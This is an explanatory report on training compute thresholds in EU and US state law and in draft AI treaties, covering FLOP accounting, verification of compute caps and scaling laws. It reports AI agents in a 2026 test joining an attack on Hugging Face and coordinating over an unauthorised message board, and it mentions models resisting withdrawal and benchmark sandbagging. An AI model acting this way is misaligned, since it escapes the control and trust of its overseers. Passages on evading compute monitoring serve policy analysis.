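# Training compute thresholds as a shared limit for the different aims of an AI treaty

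## What is a training compute threshold, and what is an AI treaty for?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A training compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal rule applies to a training run. The European Union and two US states have written such thresholds into law, and a developer who crosses one must report to the authorities, test the model or take other precautions. Several draft international agreements on AI would use a threshold more strictly, as a limit on what any company or government may train. This single limit is meant to reduce misuse of AI, prevent a loss of human control over it and slow a race between countries.

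Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for decimal numbers. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means running data through the model and adjusting the parameters until its outputs improve. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the speed of the car.

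### Counting a training run

To get from speed to a total, one multiplies:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip delivers on average over the run. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so utilisation is well below one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a simplified example that leaves out utilisation. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs continuously for a week. Multiplying this by the number of chips gives the total for a cluster.

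The standard reference chip today is a later one, the Nvidia H100, which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s, enough to fill two ordinary AI servers, perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At full speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in 625,000 seconds, a little over a week. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they take about eighteen days.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. It would pass 10^25 in under three days and 10^22 in about four minutes. A developer with a tenth of the chips could still reach 10^26 by running them for ten months, because the total counts operations regardless of speed. A rule about FLOP/s would instead apply to anyone who owns a powerful cluster, whatever they use it for.

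Deciding what to count in the total is harder than doing the multiplication. Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

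A training compute threshold does not count the operations used for inference, the process by which a trained model produces answers. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference, so a trillion inferences would equal the training run. Across hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more operations than training.

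There is no agreed standard for measuring compute across the stages of training. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier trial runs and later post-training. Heim and Koessler defend this practice, arguing that the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that recounting would be impractical when many downstream developers fine-tune the same model. They also estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1% of pre-training compute, and the largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. This last argument rests on models from 2024 and is the most likely to become outdated.

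Lawmakers have mostly chosen the wider count. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and post-training adds another 14%, pre-training alone stays under a 10^26 threshold, but the total of about 1.03 × 10^26 exceeds it.

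### Caps and triggers

A threshold has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to crossing it. If training above the threshold is prohibited, the threshold is a cap. If developers must instead report the run, test the model, accept monitoring or obtain a licence, the threshold is a trigger, and those who meet the requirement may carry on. A licensing trigger can become a cap for a particular developer if the regulator has the power to refuse the licence.

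The distinction matters when the threshold catches a harmless model. Under a trigger, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, while under a cap nobody builds the model at all. Heim and Koessler recommend triggers for roughly this reason. They consider training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses, so they would use the threshold as a first filter and let evaluations of the model determine the lasting precautions. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them later. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a filter and a trigger, and they want a mechanism for updating it.

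Current law follows that advice and uses every threshold as a trigger. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the deadline for notification as two weeks. It also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, the earliest of them GPT-4 in March 2023. Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

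American state laws use that higher figure. In California, a 2025 law called SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form on 27 March 2026, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, as Rijo reports. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

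The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above that number, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial tests. A separate reporting rule covered computing clusters above a certain capacity in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a 10^25 threshold for federal law is now in dispute. Treaty drafts differ from all these laws in proposing caps on training compute and in using much lower numbers.

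### Three dangers

The case for an international agreement starts from three different fears, and each has its own culprit.

Misuse means that people such as terrorists, criminals or hostile governments deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, and the model does what they want. Pistillo and colleagues list disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons among the possible uses. The aim is to prevent attacks that the attackers could not have carried out, or not on the same scale, without the model's help. For example, a group with little training in biology might obtain working guidance for making a pathogen. Domestic law can address only part of this problem, because if a developer in one country publishes a model's parameters as open weights, anyone abroad with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

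Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it, in ways they cannot correct. It can happen without any malicious person being involved. The heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as *'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times reported. A small-scale event in July 2026 gives some idea of how this could happen. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in August 2026, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents coordinated over a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI found out about a week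 later and moved to contain them. A treaty on loss of control tries to prevent an event in which such containment fails.

This concerns more than one government because an AI system that could not be corrected would be a problem for other countries as well as the one that built it. Some of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with less and less human involvement. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a forum in Hong Kong that this process had already begun, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish site DonanımHaber.

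States or companies in a race speed up development because they fear falling behind, and they accept risks that they would refuse if they had no rivals. The United States and China each fear that the other will get ahead. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the commanding heights of science and technology. To address this, a treaty would need to prevent a hasty decision to train or deploy a system before anyone has checked it, and a war that begins by mistake. War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence policy, describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026.

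Companies face the same pressure on a smaller scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the pre-training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. He called even that delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A state that slows down alone loses ground in the same way, which is the main reason to seek a treaty for this aim instead of relying on domestic law.

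### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits training compute, and neither the United States nor China has committed to slower AI development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. It called the first the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other. War on the Rocks classes both as confidence-building measures, in the tradition of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and do not restrict AI development.

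The US and China met again in the autumn but put little in writing. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the two countries had held technical-level discussions on AI safeguards and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would continue regardless, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of the written statements from the summit mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's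 access to advanced AI chips.

The governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) noted that Trump and Xi were due to meet later in December, for a record fourth time that year. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reported that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones. But Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

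Company heads have asked for more than either government has offered. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei named two ways US law could deliberately slow the most powerful models. One is to limit the compute that companies use to raise capability. The other, which he prefers, is to forbid training and deployment beyond a given level of capability unless adequate safeguards are in place, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Altman and Brockman likewise proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

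China has shown little enthusiasm for slowing down. According to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Beijing dismissed Amodei's earlier essay on the subject as a Cold War script. That essay had also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum also rejected the new calls to slow down, although they favoured working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, not to AI development in general.

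## Why count training compute rather than measure capability?

Amodei and Gao Wen disagree about slowing AI down, but both would restrict systems based on what those systems might do. Treaty drafts instead limit training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a system, which is at best a proxy for its abilities. One detailed draft also treats a limit on capability as preferable, but uses compute because developers can estimate it before a training run starts and inspectors can find and count the machines that supply it.

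### Judging a model before it exists

That team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The team argues that testers can find out what a model is able to do only once it exists, and if it is dangerous, its developer may already be unable to contain it. Developers know roughly how many FLOP a training run will take before they start, so a government can forbid the run before the model exists.

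The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would each have to approve the run in writing before it could begin.

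The timing argument would fail if someone could predict a model's abilities before training it. AI companies can predict a large model's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text. They train small models, measure how the loss falls as compute grows, and extrapolate. But the predicted loss does not show whether the model could, for example, do AI research on its own. That would require connecting the loss to benchmark scores and the benchmark scores to real work, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the last step notoriously difficult. The extrapolation also assumes that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both change.

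A better objection is that developers can measure capability before training ends. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run, and they can test each one and stop if they dislike the result. Scher and colleagues also use checkpoints, which their treaty's technical body could demand before ordering a pause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals of training compute. A capability limit could then stop a run before it finishes.

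Measuring capability would work only if the tests caught the danger in time. Testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, and a test score may be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world. How much this matters depends on the harm a missed capability could do. If tests miss a model's ability to help a criminal write malicious software, the mistake is harmful, but the developer can still withdraw the model. If the model can resist withdrawal, the developer may not get another chance to test it.

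A model can also be dangerous before its developer releases it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that thieves can steal a model's parameters, and that a copy runs on so few chips that it is very hard to find. They add that a model used only inside a company may be especially risky, because it can more easily reach private code and data, including its own parameters. Testing also carries some danger, since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during a test. However, OpenAI contained the agents involved, so the attack is weak evidence that a trained model can escape permanently.

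### Four properties of computing hardware

The timing argument explains why a limit should apply before training, but not why it should be on compute. A government could also try to control the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than any of these because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and very few companies can supply it.

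Large AI supercomputers can be detected by their size and power use. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type used to train GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres worldwide were in that class in 2023. Such buildings need permits, grid connections and large cooling systems that show up on satellite images. But an owner can put some of them underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers, so finding the building does not prove that it contains AI chips.

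*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a more recent count by Epoch AI, which identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence service could find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

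Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A developer must own or rent chips to run a computation, and the owner can cut off a renter by disconnecting the network or the power. According to Sastry and colleagues, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, so they could shut out many developers by refusing to serve them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because once someone publishes a paper or a dataset, others can copy it at almost no cost, and removing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.

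Inspectors can also quantify hardware, because they can count chips and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, which lets an inspector convert a mix of chips into a single figure. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft counts a run's operations both as the chips performed them and as their 16-bit equivalents. It uses whichever total is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats. Nobody can measure talent this way. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

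Governments could track AI chips because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A treaty body could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today or in the next few years. However, they assess only technical feasibility, not politics, which matter a great deal when most of the production is in Taiwan. Registering chips at the factory would also miss the millions already in use.

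Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient of AI, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

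Researchers who favour compute governance based these ratings on judgement, not measurement. The last column is the most useful for the timing argument. A trained model is hard to detect and quantify, which is a reason to act before it exists.

### Advantages of the FLOP count itself

The positive case rests partly on hardware and partly on the number of FLOP used in training. Heim and Koessler list six features that make this number useful to a regulator, and four of them recur in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). The most important feature, without which the others would be of little use, is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws.

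A regulator can learn how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so developers plan carefully, and they can calculate the FLOP from the model's design and the amount of training data. After the run, they can calculate it again from their chip usage. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two results to check what a developer declares.

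Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could stay under a limit on benchmark scores by adjusting the model to do worse on the benchmark while keeping most of its ability, but using less compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model. Once algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same ability with less compute, though Heim and Koessler regard this as normal progress rather than evasion.

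Outsiders can in principle confirm a developer's training compute figure without seeing trade secrets. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computation each customer buys, without access to the model or the data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, US and UK regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

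Finally, a compute threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and excluding the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Only rich organisations can spend that much, so a rule at either level does not affect universities or most start-ups.

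That advantage mostly disappears at the levels in the draft treaty. At the same price per FLOP, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and 10^22 FLOP about $7,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but a university group could easily cross it on purpose and would then need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

### From counting chips to counting the FLOP of one run

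The four properties belong to chips, whereas a treaty threshold limits the FLOP of a single training run. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these are different measurements. A cluster's speed determines how large a run it could perform, but doesn't show which runs actually took place.

At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the previous section performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An inspector who has counted the chips knows this total but not how it was used. The owner could have trained one model with 10^27 FLOP, a dozen with 10^26 or more than a thousand with 10^24, or could have trained nothing and used the chips all year to answer users' questions.

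To tell these cases apart, a verifier needs evidence about how the owner used the chips. Baker and colleagues start by requiring states and companies to declare their large clusters and what they run on them. The verifier must then establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
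- There are no undeclared clusters.

Any one of these checks can fail, and a state that wants to cheat will target the weakest, so the whole system is roughly as reliable as that check. Detectability and a concentrated supply chain help find undeclared clusters, but they do little to establish what a known cluster has been used for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a verifier might check for forbidden training runs. The verifier first excludes machines that could not contribute to a large run, such as personal computers. The operators of the remaining data centres keep a register of every job. The verifier then uses a data centre that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the jobs and check that the results match. If the verifier can account for enough chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour),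 too few are left unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run.

The acceptable number of unexplained chip-hours depends on the threshold. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. The example cluster supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over that year, the verifier could leave no more than about 8% of them unexplained. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be about 0.08%.

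Verification research has mostly focused on detecting violations far above the cap. Baker and colleagues study only cases in which thousands of high-end chips run for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixteen times the cap in the draft treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that checks based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

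The checks also have practical problems. Repeating a job requires a computing facility that rival states both trust and access to the developer's code and model, which a state may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Measuring the chips' power use from outside exposes fewer secrets, but a state could disguise training as inference by running it 20% slower. Inspectors could read the code on the chips without any new technology, but few governments would welcome that. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying a limit on large runs looks difficult and that most of the methods need years of development.

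Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already control. They argue that if monitoring leaves doubt, the inspectors can cut power to the whole facility. This is a reliable last resort, but it also stops every permitted use of the chips, so a state would be reluctant to accept it except in an emergency.

One way around the problem is to limit speed so that a forbidden run takes too long. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could then send text to users but not train a model together with other pods. At full speed, 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three months to reach 10^24, so pods of that size could enforce the thresholds in current law but not the cap in the draft treaty.

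Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would not have to know what it was used for, because its speed limits the size of any training run.

Both versions assume that training needs chips with fast connections between them. Researchers are working on distributed training, in which many small groups of chips in different places train one model while exchanging less data than usual. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a main way someone could train a very dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor. To prevent this, an agreement might have to restrict memory as well as speed on unmonitored clusters, or lower the permitted cluster size further.

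### First filter or final decision?

Even a perfect FLOP count would be an imperfect proxy for risk. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

That is why they want the threshold to be only a first filter, with evaluations of the model used to decide the lasting precautions. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their risks, but the user count does not determine what they must change.

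*Beyond Training* (2026) also calls compute thresholds useful for pre-screening but notes that they do not govern what happens after training. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep changing what a given number of FLOP can achieve.

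A treaty cap conflicts with this advice in two ways. Heim and Koessler say that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold, so that it applies to fewer models. The draft treaty has the strictest possible requirement, a ban, at a tenth of the level at which the EU asks developers to notify the Commission. A threshold that follows the top 10 to 20 models would also rise as developers train larger ones, but a cap meant to hold capability down must stay the same or fall.

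The disagreement is about timing. If regulators can test a model after training and still control it, a filter works, and a cap would needlessly stop harmless models that tests would have cleared. If the first sufficiently dangerous model cannot be controlled, regulators have to decide before training, when compute is one of the few things anyone can measure. Scher and colleagues believe the second case applies to superintelligence. Their cap allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so that it stops fewer harmless models.

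However, they cannot show that 10^24 FLOP is the right number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It concedes that adopting its thresholds would still mean betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms and data available when the treaty takes effect.

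## How closely does training compute track capability?

Whether a threshold of 10^24 FLOP works depends on how much ability a developer can get out of a given amount of computation. It is well established that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error in a very regular way, as long as developers keep to the same methods and the same kind of data. It is harder to say which useful abilities come with a lower error, and harder still to say how much harm those abilities make possible. Since 2024, companies have also improved their models in ways that add little to a count of pre-training FLOP.

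### Scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it was certain of it. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and sometimes report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

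A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates the loss to the size of the training run. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020 and found that loss falls as a power of compute. Later versions add a floor:

L(C) = L_min + a × C^(−α)

In this formula, C is training compute, a and α are constants that researchers fit to small runs, and L_min is the loss that remains however large the run is, because text is partly unpredictable.

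Suppose the floor is 1.70, the loss at 10^24 FLOP is 0.24 above it, and α is 0.15. These values are close to those in a fit that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. The formula then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.240 | 1.94 | 7.0 |
| 10^25 | 0.170 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| 10^26 | 0.120 | 1.82 | 6.2 |
| 10^27 | 0.085 | 1.79 | 6.0 |

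Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes a hundredfold increase. The returns diminish but are predictable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict a run's capabilities from its inputs, and that most plans for regulating frontier AI assumed this would continue.

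The formula holds only while the method stays the same, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the same work. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, then used slightly more compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both runs took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%. A regulator who knew only the two FLOP totals would have expected the two models to be almost equally capable.

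### From loss to useful ability

A model's loss does not directly show what it can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed using them to compare developers. But he writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

Abilities can seem to appear suddenly, partly because many useful tasks need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Accuracy on each step improves gradually, but someone who tests only the whole task sees what looks like a sudden jump.

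Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model answers correctly only when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so two models with the same loss can get different scores if one spreads the remaining probability over several wrong answers and the other puts most of it on one.

Scores on individual tasks can jump as training compute grows, but averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), using eleven model architectures whose training compute ranged over five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times more compute, his average error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points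 for individual tasks. The smaller error is good enough for ranking models, but the larger one is more relevant to a treaty, whose aims involve particular abilities such as designing a pathogen or doing AI research unaided.

Owen's models were also fairly similar to one another in method. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models from many developers. They found that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into those factors. FLOP is a good guide to ability within a family, but models from different families can have quite different abilities at the same FLOP.

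In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted a score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of quality, such as a rating based on human comparisons of the models' answers, and then converted it into a score. For their forecasts of leading models, they chose a method that starts from the release date. This method may work because a release date reflects larger runs, better algorithms and better data all at once. Their choice is only weak evidence against compute as a predictor, since many developers do not publish their FLOP totals.

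Capability also depends on what people do with a finished model. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that at the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while general-purpose agents that had received little extra work would solve 54%. Much of that 33-point gap comes from the tools and instructions that developers build around a model, which add little or nothing to its training compute. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the extra computation that models had begun to use when answering.

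### From ability to harm

Heim and Koessler point out that risk depends on factors outside the model. Suppose a company runs one copy of a model on its own servers, refuses dangerous requests and watches for abuse, while someone else downloads another copy as open weights and removes the refusals by fine-tuning. The copies have almost the same training compute and the same abilities, but the second is much more useful to a criminal.

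A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences cannot hold a conversation or write software, but it may be able to help design a dangerous organism despite using far less training compute than a leading chatbot. Biden's executive order accounted for this with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of its general threshold.

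California's lawmakers also recognised that a high general threshold will miss some dangerous models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Large models and strong models

For several years, the largest models were usually the most capable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main GPT model took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training when OpenAI released it in August 2025. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

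GPT-4.5 had already disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. He also estimates that a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 AI chips OpenAI owned at the start of 2025. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and it had found cheaper ways to improve its models. Transformer concludes that growth in pre-training had only paused, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

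In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier of capability, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) attributed the same claim to the company.

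McCandlish gave no total for any individual model, and it is unclear from his reported wording whether he included reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the claim. If it is accurate and covers every stage of training, most of the year's Claude models fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws.

Training compute has become a weak way to rank models by capability, as a comparison with GPT-4 shows. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At one-third utilisation, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and is now far less capable.

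### The dispute over 10^25

McCandlish's claim bears on a dispute over federal law. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a draft safety bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies that really are at the frontier, but thought that, as written, it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

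Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out five principles for federal legislation. Under the first, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes both principles.

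Sacks renewed his objection the same day. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A rule at 10^25 would therefore also apply to developers of much less capable systems, and rich companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Amodei wants the law because he fears biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control.

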